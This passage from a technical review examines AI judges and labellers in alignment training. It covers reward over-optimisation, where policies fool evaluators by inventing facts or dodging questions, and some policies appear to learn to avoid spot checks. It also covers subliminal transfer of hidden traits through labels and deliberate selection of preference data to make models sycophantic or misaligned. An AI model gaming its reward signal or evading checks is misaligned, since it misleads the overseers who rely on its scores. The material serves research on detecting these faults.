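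The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but it scored only 39.1% on hard technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning evaluator that compared answers in pairs, used a similar approach. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policies built on the two Qwen models did less well.

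Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have been crucial. When the team trained reasoning evaluators by reinforcement learning alone, policies trained against them over-optimised in the usual way, and their gold scores fell. A plausible explanation is that an evaluator that closely copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the evaluator also fools the judge. A cruder evaluator has faults the gold judge doesn't share, so a policy that exploited them would get a low gold score. If so, both kinds of training produced over-optimised policies, but the gold judge could detect only one kind. No human raters graded either kind, so the experiment can't show which was worse for users.

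### Similar agreement, different policies

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured each evaluator's agreement with the gold judge on 738 fixed test examples, using Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied by 100 here). The table compares those figures with what happened to the policies' gold scores.

| Evaluator | Alpha | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
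| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Over-optimised, more than with 200 tokens |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning |
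| 4B, imitated full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitated full reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | High |

A 14-billion-parameter evaluator with an alpha of 87.8 failed by the gold judge's standard, while a 4-billion-parameter one with an alpha of 85.9 succeeded. Three evaluators with an alpha of about 86 had three different outcomes. The rubric-assisted evaluator had the highest agreement, but the policies trained against it over-optimised.

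A fixed test set can easily miss the errors that matter in training. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a feature that earns an undeserved top score. A random test set of 738 answers would contain no such answer 93% of the time. A policy that writes 1,024 answers at each of 1,200 steps would produce the feature more than 120 times by chance alone. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the feature would soon become common. The test answers in this experiment also came from other models, so they could hardly include tricks that the policy had not yet produced.

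Policies trained against equally accurate evaluators can also develop opposite faults. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one evaluator from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model on comparisons from the same pool. They gave the Qwen evaluator less data so that both were right on 79.8% of held-out pairs. The gold standard was the average of two larger reward models. After training the policies, they asked them 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and towns.

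| Policy | Invented details about non-existent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen evaluator | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama evaluator | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen evaluator | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained with the Llama evaluator | 30% | 98% |

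The Qwen evaluator gave higher scores to confident detail, whether or not it was true. The Llama evaluator gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and policies trained against it learned to explain how to look something up instead of answering. A user would notice the difference at once, but the accuracy figures did not reflect it.

Evaluators that reason do not always train better policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which tested training on creative writing, evaluators that reasoned first were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but those that gave only a verdict trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. This does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' result, because the reasoning evaluators had learned by reinforcement learning alone, a method that also failed in Liu and colleagues' tests. The gold judge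 in the creative-writing study gave only verdicts, so its outputs contained no reasoning for the evaluators to learn from.

Agreement on a test set is still somewhat informative. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that evaluators with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy often fails to predict its usefulness, but the two mostly went together in one case. Judges that gave their verdict before explaining it were the most accurate in five of eight settings and trained the best policies in 12 of 16. So agreement may be a fair guide when comparing evaluators of the same design, but even that isn't certain, because in the creative-writing study some partly trained reasoning evaluators produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions.

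### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The usual precaution against over-optimisation is a KL penalty on moving away from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. The policy didn't move as far, but its gold score at any given distance was no better. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning evaluator, and the policies over-optimised at all of them.

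Wang and colleagues had more success. With their standard penalty, gold scores levelled off instead of falling. To measure how much of the apparent progress was real, they compared the two gains:

$$1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in evaluator's score}}$$

If the evaluator's score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1, half of the gain is unsupported. By the end of training, the unsupported share was 41% to 66%, depending on the pair of models. The same policies invented facts or avoided questions, so a policy can develop serious new faults while its gold score stays level.

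Another remedy is to train several evaluators and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five evaluators on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold judge. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

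Suppose the evaluators score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, only because of the 7. The second method compares the lowest scores, 2 and 2.5, so it prefers the other answer. The third method subtracts half the variance from the average. The first answer's variance is 4, so its score drops to 1, and the third method also prefers the other answer.

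In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, even after the team deliberately reversed 25% of the labels. Averaging did over-optimise with the reversed labels. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single evaluator by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and combining them with a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single evaluator needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Four or five evaluators gave most of the benefit.

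These results are strong, but the conditions suited the method because Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random. If the labeller's errors are systematic, all five evaluators will learn them, and the method will have no disagreement to act on. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that evaluators built on the same pretrained model tend to make the same errors.

Giving the evaluator rubrics helped less. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge write a rubric for every prompt, which the 14-billion-parameter evaluator used both in its own training and when it scored the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained evaluator's alpha from 41.7 to 60.9, but they improved the trained evaluator only slightly, and policies trained against it still over-optimised.

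Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the evaluator. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new evaluator, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same diminishing gains from repeated human feedback. It also notes that DPO degrades similarly when training goes too far, so leaving out the evaluator doesn't solve the problem.

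*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model continuously, using the policy's internal activations. In one example, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Activations may reveal that the policy has started to exploit such a bias, but not what people would have preferred.

Wang and colleagues tested random checks during training. For each checked answer, they replaced the evaluator's score with the gold score and penalized the policy if the evaluator had overrated the answer by too much. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers with a light penalty gave a win rate about 4 percentage points higher than checking 2% with a heavy one. Rare checks with heavy penalties were barely better than no checks. When the team instead checked only suspicious answers, slightly more answers than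 expected fell just below the threshold for a check, an early sign that policies may learn to avoid checks.

Using people as the checkers would be expensive. The study's main training runs produced 512 answers at each of 600 steps, so checking a fifth of them would take about 61,000 human verdicts for a single policy.

### When the gold judge is wrong

All these remedies aim to bring the policy's behaviour closer to the gold judge's preferences. They can't correct the gold judge, because the experiment counts its mistakes as the truth. For the riddle about something full of holes that still holds water, the evaluator picked a description of a pothole from 30,000 answers. The gold judge gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge", so the experiment counted the pothole answer as better.

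Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup covers the gap between the evaluator and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Real labelling processes have both gaps. They also warn that reward models resemble each other, so an evaluator may match a gold model more easily than it would match people.

The gold judge's agreement with people therefore matters a great deal, but there is little evidence about it. In the creative-writing study, the gold judge agreed with held-out Reddit votes on 79% of story pairs. But people had written those stories, and nobody checked its verdicts on what the policies wrote after training. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b for its general ability and readable reasoning, and report no figure for its agreement with people.

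A second judge can expose some errors. Wang and colleagues compared their gold standard with judges from two other model families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of pairs. But a second judge can share the weakness that the policy has learned to exploit, as GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so an unrelated judge might have scored the same outputs differently. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4.1 because its fixed versions make results easier to reproduce.

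## Traits that pass from a judge to a student through its labels

A labeller's preference for long answers can pass to the policy because length is visible in the answers themselves. Models can also pass on traits that aren't visible in the data, which Alex Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained another copy of the same model (the student) on the lists. The student tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. The best-known version used GPT-4.1, according to the 2025 forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, and another passed on misaligned behaviour through a model's written reasoning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also passed through eight other kinds of task.

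Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activations the same way, which also changes its answers about animals. Other models represent concepts differently, so the trait rarely passes to them through numbers.

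In these experiments, the teacher writes the training text. A labeller only chooses between answers or scores them, which transmits far less information.

### A judge that loves cats

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone can carry a trait. Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no instructions about animals and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was another copy of Qwen 2.5 7B with instructions to love cats, lions or pandas. For each continuation $c$, the team calculated how much the instruction raised its probability:

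$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{loves cats}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral})$$

The continuation with the highest value became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The team then trained the student either to imitate the preferred answers alone or with DPO on the pairs. They also trained a "swapped" student with the labels reversed and a control student with labels from a judge that had no favourite animal.

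Finally, they asked each student to pick its favourite of five animals, using 50 wordings of the question, and converted its answer probabilities into a preference score. The table shows shifts in that score, which are useful for comparing conditions but are not percentages of answers.

| Animal and training method | Normal labels against control | Swapped labels against control | Total gap | Total gap after second round |
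|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, imitation | +0.90 | −0.32 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| Lion, imitation | +1.98 | −0.28 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Panda, imitation | +1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Cat, DPO | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion, DPO | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda, DPO | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

In the first round, normal labels always raised the preference and swapped labels always lowered it, as expected if the labels carried the trait. For comparison, students trained on numbers that a biased teacher wrote shifted by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. DPO on labels came close to these shifts for cats and far exceeded them for lions, but had almost no effect for pandas.

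In the second round, the trained students wrote new continuations for the judge to label. The gap grew for all three animals with imitation but shrank for all three with DPO, so repeated labelling does not always strengthen a trait. The paper's margins of error reflect only variation across the 50 question wordings, not variation between training runs.

These labels also differ from ordinary ones because a labeller doesn't normally compare its own probabilities under two sets of instructions. The paper describes each label as a single bit, but choosing the best and worst of five continuations has 20 possible outcomes, so a label can carry more than four bits.

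Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more ordinary judge, which saw two continuations and chose the one it preferred. For each question wording, they compared how strongly the normal and swapped students preferred the target animal. If the labels had no effect, the normal student should show the stronger preference about half the time. When the judge had only been told to love the animal, the normal student did so on 0% of wordings for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had also learned the preference in training, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. The cat results are so far below half that they suggest something other than the judge's favourite animal was changing the student's preferences.

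### Small shifts in reinforcement learning

Subtracting the neutral judge's probabilities isolates the effect of the favourite animal. Kim and Choi (2026) calculate in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that this step would have removed 96% to 99.6% of the judges' influence on the scores in their experiments. They left that influence in to test whether the trait would still pass to the student.

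The students were a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student with a favourite animal, and it scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list. Training used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards each answer based on how its score compares with those of the others in its group.

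Such training also changes a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal. Kim and Choi therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite animal. For each student, they subtracted the log-probability of the second animal's name from that of the first. Transfer, $S$, is half the difference between the two students' changes in this value.

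Kim and Choi tested all 48 combinations of two students, two kinds of list, six pairs of animals and two ways of giving the judge its preference (instructions or fine-tuning). They excluded two combinations because the student produced too few valid lists. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, always towards the animal the judge preferred. At that rate, about one of the 17 would be expected to be a false alarm.

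The shifts were very small. A typical $S$ of 0.035 means that the paired students' relative odds for the two names differ by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. If one student gave the two animals equal odds, the other would favour the first by 51.7% to 48.3%. Kim and Choi also checked, for 12 combinations, which animals the students actually named. They found a change in two, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

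An intervention by Kim and Choi provides good evidence that the scores carried the trait. In two combinations, they split the reward into the part that both judges shared and the part on which the judges differed. Removing only the difference eliminated the transfer, although the students still moved just as far from their starting point and their lists stayed just as valid.

### The four stages, and judges from other models

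Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages: emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. In emission, the judge's favourite animal affects its scores, as it did in 45 of the 46 combinations. The cues were trivial, with judges scoring invented words favouring those that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges scoring numbers slightly favouring larger or smaller ones.

Absorption depends on the student as well. For a single training step,

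$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_{c} d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $c$. The term $k(c)$ measures how far reinforcing that list would push the student's preference towards the first animal.

Suppose the values of $d$ for four lists are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. If one student's values of $k$ are 3, 1, −1 and −3, the sum of the products $dk$ is 1.4, and the student's preference moves towards the judge's animal. If another student's values are 1, −2, 2 and −1, the sum is zero, and the same scores do not change its preference.

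In the transfer stage, these pushes must add up over 80 training steps. The student's lists change during training, and in some combinations the direction of the push reversed. In the behaviour stage, the shift must reach the words the student would use in an answer. A student may become more likely to complete a fixed sentence with "sloth" without becoming more likely to begin its own answer with "Sloth".

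To test unrelated judges, Kim and Choi replaced each judge with one built on the other student's model. Emission still occurred in 45 combinations, but they detected no transfer in any of them. They also detected none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, even though some of these judges came from the student's own family. The other models also gave scores that reflected the favourite animal, but they favoured different lists than the student's own judge did.

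The original effects were so small that weaker ones could easily have gone undetected. But when Kim and Choi pooled all 46 combinations, transfer from the student's own model was clearly stronger than transfer from the other family.

This result is fairly reassuring for chains in which a large model's labels train a smaller evaluator from another family, but Kim and Choi trained no evaluator, so their experiment covers only part of such a chain. An evaluator could copy the labeller's preference for certain letters, but whether that became a preference for elephants would presumably still depend on the policy's own weights. The result is less reassuring where the judge and policy share weights, as in DeepSeek-V4, although that judge doesn't simply reward the text to which it assigns the highest probability.

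### From number lists to real preference data

A preference for otters is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Six of 12 combinations showed transfer at the end of training, but in two of them the student moved away from the judge's trait. The students' choices between answers shifted towards the judge's trait by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi suggest measuring emission and absorption before training to screen a judge for undesirable traits. In this experiment, the three combinations with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, but the early measurements didn't predict the two later reversals.

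Ordinary preference data may carry traits more easily. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes logit-linear selection, which picks pairs from an existing dataset without changing their labels. It favours pairs in which an instruction such as "You really love owls" most increases a model's preference for the answer already marked as better. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected this way from a public preference dataset made several different student models more sycophantic or misaligned than randomly selected pairs did.

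Unlike the traits in Kim and Choi's experiment, these crossed between models, possibly because natural language contains faint cues that many models can learn from. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring positive feelings about Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom between model families through normal-looking text. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that later work on such text attributed the transfer to subtle traces of the preference in it.

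Logit-linear selection searches for a chosen trait, so it is better evidence about deliberate tampering than about accidents. Developers do use models to filter preference pairs, but usually for quality. An attacker who controlled that filter could shape the policy without changing any labels, so someone who checked the labels against human judgments might find nothing wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal when it saw the system prompt used in training,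 but in 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues show that a trait can pass to a student without LoRA, given enough data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with all its weights updated named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest LoRA add-on. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. In their tests of logit-linear selection, a stronger KL penalty increased the transfer, so a developer who strengthens the penalty to limit over-optimisation could make hidden traits more likely to pass to the student.

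Large datasets and such penalties are normal in real training, so the effect can't be dismissed as a quirk of small experiments. But none of these studies showed a strong labeller's ordinary verdicts passing a hidden trait to an unrelated policy. For most developers, biases visible in the answers are a more pressing concern.

### Preference leakage

A judge may overrate a student that has picked up the style of a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained a separate student on each model's answers and had the three models judge the students against each other. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the preference leakage score simplifies to

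$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

The score is 20% if each judge picks its own student 60% of the time, and zero if the judges agree with each other. With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama.

These students had learned from text the models wrote. In a further test, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers, and the team trained the students on those choices with DPO. The score was 5.2%, which corresponds to each judge picking its own student about 52.6% of the time, compared with 61.8% for students trained on written answers. A model's labels seem to pass on much less of its style than its text does.

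The score also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. For GPT-4o and Gemini's students, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was another model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and to 2.8% when it was an older model from the same company. Much of the bias comes from style. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to reveal the bias.

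A positive score doesn't show which judge is wrong, because two judges can legitimately prefer different qualities. Li and colleagues therefore also used comparisons that people had judged, each with one answer from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 was 17.8 percentage points more likely to err in favor of the related model's answer than against it. Changing the instructions did not help, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

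### Errors that models share

Using judges from several companies should reduce this favouritism, but the judges may still make the same mistakes. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, looked for shared mistakes among 18 models from six families. For each pair of models, they computed

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t})$$

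where $T$ is the number of questions and $Y_{i,t}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets question $t$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The term $p_{i,t}$ is the model's expected error rate on questions of that difficulty, and $a_t$ gives more weight to easy questions. If two models each fail 10% of a set of equally easy questions, independent errors would make both fail on 1%. If both fail on 4%, the extra three points suggest that they share a weakness.

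On multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology, many pairs of models got the same questions wrong more often than chance would predict, especially pairs from the same family. The errors of GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also correlated across families, partly because these models tended to choose the same wrong answers. Three models from these families set most of the labels in the safety benchmark GuardZoo by unanimous vote. They were different versions from the ones tested here, but the result is a reason not to treat such votes as three independent opinions.

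Kuai and colleagues then had three of the models judge answers to other questions. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the less reliable its approval of that model's answers tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.51, or 0.44 on a mathematics test). The study doesn't establish that shared errors cause this, because it measures reliability as the share of approved answers that are correct, which also falls when the judged model is weaker. For example, a judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would be right in 97% of its approvals for a model with 90% accuracy, but only 83% for a model with 60% accuracy.

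Reducing the weight of judges with shared errors brought little practical benefit. A simple majority vote of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also accounting for shared errors raised it only to 88.2%.

### A mark planted in the scores

A labeller's owner can also use the transfer of preferences to trace who has trained on its scores. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the labeller scores a student's answers from 0 to 100, then adds or subtracts five points according to a secret preference, such as for ending with "Therefore" over "So", or for one valid way of solving a programming problem over another. It adjusts only answers that score at least 60 on their merits. The student never receives the labeller's own writing.

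The researchers trained students with four such preferences at once, using nine combinations of student and labeller. Students trained on the marked scores followed the secret preferences 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points more often than students trained on unmarked scores, and their task performance hardly changed. The mark passed from GPT models to both Llama and Qwen students. Unlike Kim and Choi's hidden traits, which did not pass between model families, these preferences concern features of the answers that any student can learn. A labeller from an unrelated family may therefore protect a policy from hidden traits, but not from the labeller's systematic errors about visible features such as length or formatting.

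To detect the mark, the labeller's owner questions a suspect model and compares its habits with those of models known not to have trained on the marked scores. This method identified all eight marked models in the main test and raised no false alarms on 40 unmarked models from other families. With only 40 unmarked models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The mark was still detectable after ordinary further training, but training designed to remove it reduced the effect in one Qwen student to 1.8 points. The method also does not work on the many existing datasets whose labellers planted no mark.

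## The alternative annotator test: deciding whether a model may replace people

Before training on a model's labels, a developer has to decide whether those labels agree closely enough with people's. There is no accepted standard for how high that agreement must be. WildGuard's audit, for example, found 82% agreement on harmful answers but set no minimum for GPT-4 to meet.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the alt-test, which gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model may replace human annotators. The model passes if it represents a group of annotators about as well as the group's own members do. The test needs at least three people to label the same small sample of items.

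### How the alt-test works

The test leaves out each annotator in turn. For every item, it scores the model's label and that annotator's label by how closely each matches the remaining annotators' labels. For categories such as "safe" and "harmful", the score is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, the score depends on the squared distance from their ratings.

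Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as person $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which person $j$ scores at least as well as the model.

Because model labels are much cheaper, the test lets the model be slightly worse. This cost allowance is $\varepsilon$, and the model beats person $j$ if $\rho_j^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. A paired t-test decides this, using

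$$t_j = \frac{\bar{d}_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $\bar{d}_j = \rho_j^h - \rho_j^f$. Each item contributes 1 if the person is closer to the others, −1 if the model is closer and 0 for a tie, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of these values. A strongly negative $t_j$ favours the model.

With several annotators, the model has several chances to win by luck. The alt-test therefore applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%. It sorts the p-values of the $m$ annotators from smallest to largest and gives the $i$-th one the cut-off

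$$\frac{i}{m} \cdot \frac{0.05}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}$$

The model wins against the annotator with the largest p-value that meets its cut-off, and against every annotator with a smaller p-value. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most.

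### An example with three annotators

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or harmful, and a model does the same. The three people agree on 80 answers, and the model disagrees with them on 7 of these. Ana is outvoted on 10 of the other 20, Ben on 7 and Cleo on 3. The model matches the majority on 8 of Ana's 10, 6 of Ben's 7 and 1 of Cleo's 3.

We first leave out Ana and compare her labels and the model's with those of Ben and Cleo. Ana is closer to them on the 7 answers where the model differed from all three people. The model is closer on the 8 answers where it matched Ben and Cleo but Ana did not. The other 85 answers are ties. For example, when Ben and Cleo disagree, Ana and the model each match exactly one of them. Repeating this for Ben and Cleo, with an allowance of 0.1, gives the following results.

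| Left out | Model closer | Person closer | $\rho_j^f$ | $\rho_j^h$ | p-value | Cut-off | Model wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.007 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Cleo | 1 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.027 | No |

The model wins against two of the three annotators and passes. Without the allowance it would not have beaten anyone, since even against Ana it leads by only one answer. In Calderon and colleagues' data, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. A developer who picks the allowance after seeing the results can therefore make almost any model pass or fail.

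Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing models by the average of $\rho_j^f$ over all annotators, which is 0.93 here. They prove that a model that always gives the majority label scores a perfect 1. A high score is therefore a sign that the model follows the annotators' consensus, and a model that repeats a mistake in that consensus scores higher for it.

### Which models passed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The last two couldn't process images, so they were excluded from two of the tasks. The table shows the results for plain prompts without worked examples.

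| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two chats (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | None |
| Rating machine-written summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | None |
| Rating emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Rating the quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini |
| Answering questions about climate articles | 4 trained | 0.15 | All except Mistral |
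| Describing features of skin lesions (images) | 6 trained | 0.15 | Gemini Pro, GPT-4o-mini |
| Finding the sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | All except Mistral |
| Guessing the star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | All six |
| Naming the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini Pro, GPT-4o |
| Describing abstract shapes (images) | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini Flash |

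The first three tasks most resemble labelling for alignment training, and no model passed on two of them, even with the largest allowance. These models are now well out of date. The MT-Bench result is also weak evidence against them, because the average item had only about two expert labels, so leaving out one expert usually left a single person to compare with. Pairs of experts agreed on only 66% of items, and GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68%. Failing the alt-test means that the sample didn't justify replacing people, either because the model is poor or because the human labels are too noisy to tell.

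Results also varied between questions within a task. On emotional support, every model passed when rating sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten questions, which tended to need more emotional intelligence or context. A developer who wants labels for several qualities should therefore test each quality separately. The prompt also affected results. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Pro typically passed on summaries when the prompt included four worked examples.

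The test needs few items, though the t-test requires at least 30. In repeated draws of three annotators, the best model for each task usually began to pass before 100 items with an allowance of 0.2, and before 50 in half of the tasks. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150. For some tasks, including MT-Bench, adding more items didn't help.

### AltRA-Test and panels without shared annotators

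The alt-test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is rare in preference data. On a public comparison site, thousands of visitors may cast a few votes each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues, including all three developers of the alt-test, presented a version for such data in *ALTRA-TEST*. AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them.

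The procedure draws a random sample of items, with repetition, and three human labels for each. It then makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three at random. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well each set of labels agrees with itself. Call the result $R_h$ for the all-human panel and $R_m$ for the mixed one. The procedure repeats this several hundred times, and the model passes if

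$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of the repetitions. The last term is the allowance, which lets disagreement grow by a tenth. If people reach an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel may fall to 0.56. If they reach only 0.20, it may fall to 0.12.

Omar and colleagues first ran simulations in which they knew the true labels. Models more accurate than the simulated people passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5% of the time. With two possible labels, the more accurate models passed only 82% of the time, even with 200 items. Safe-or-harmful tags and pairwise choices both have two labels, so the roughly 100 items the team generally recommends are probably too few for much alignment data.

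The team then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with each model labelling only the kinds of data it could process. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95, or 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed on 8 of 17.

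Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed when rating restaurant reviews by stars, as in the 2025 study. None passed when rating how persuasive arguments were, a task where human labels had an alpha of 0.31 and the best mixed panel reached 0.18. On MultiPref, where people recorded how strongly they preferred one of two answers, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33.

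One of the image datasets had reference labels, so the team could compare the test's verdicts with accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, who was right 94% of the time, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good support for the method, though the task had clear right answers and very high human agreement.

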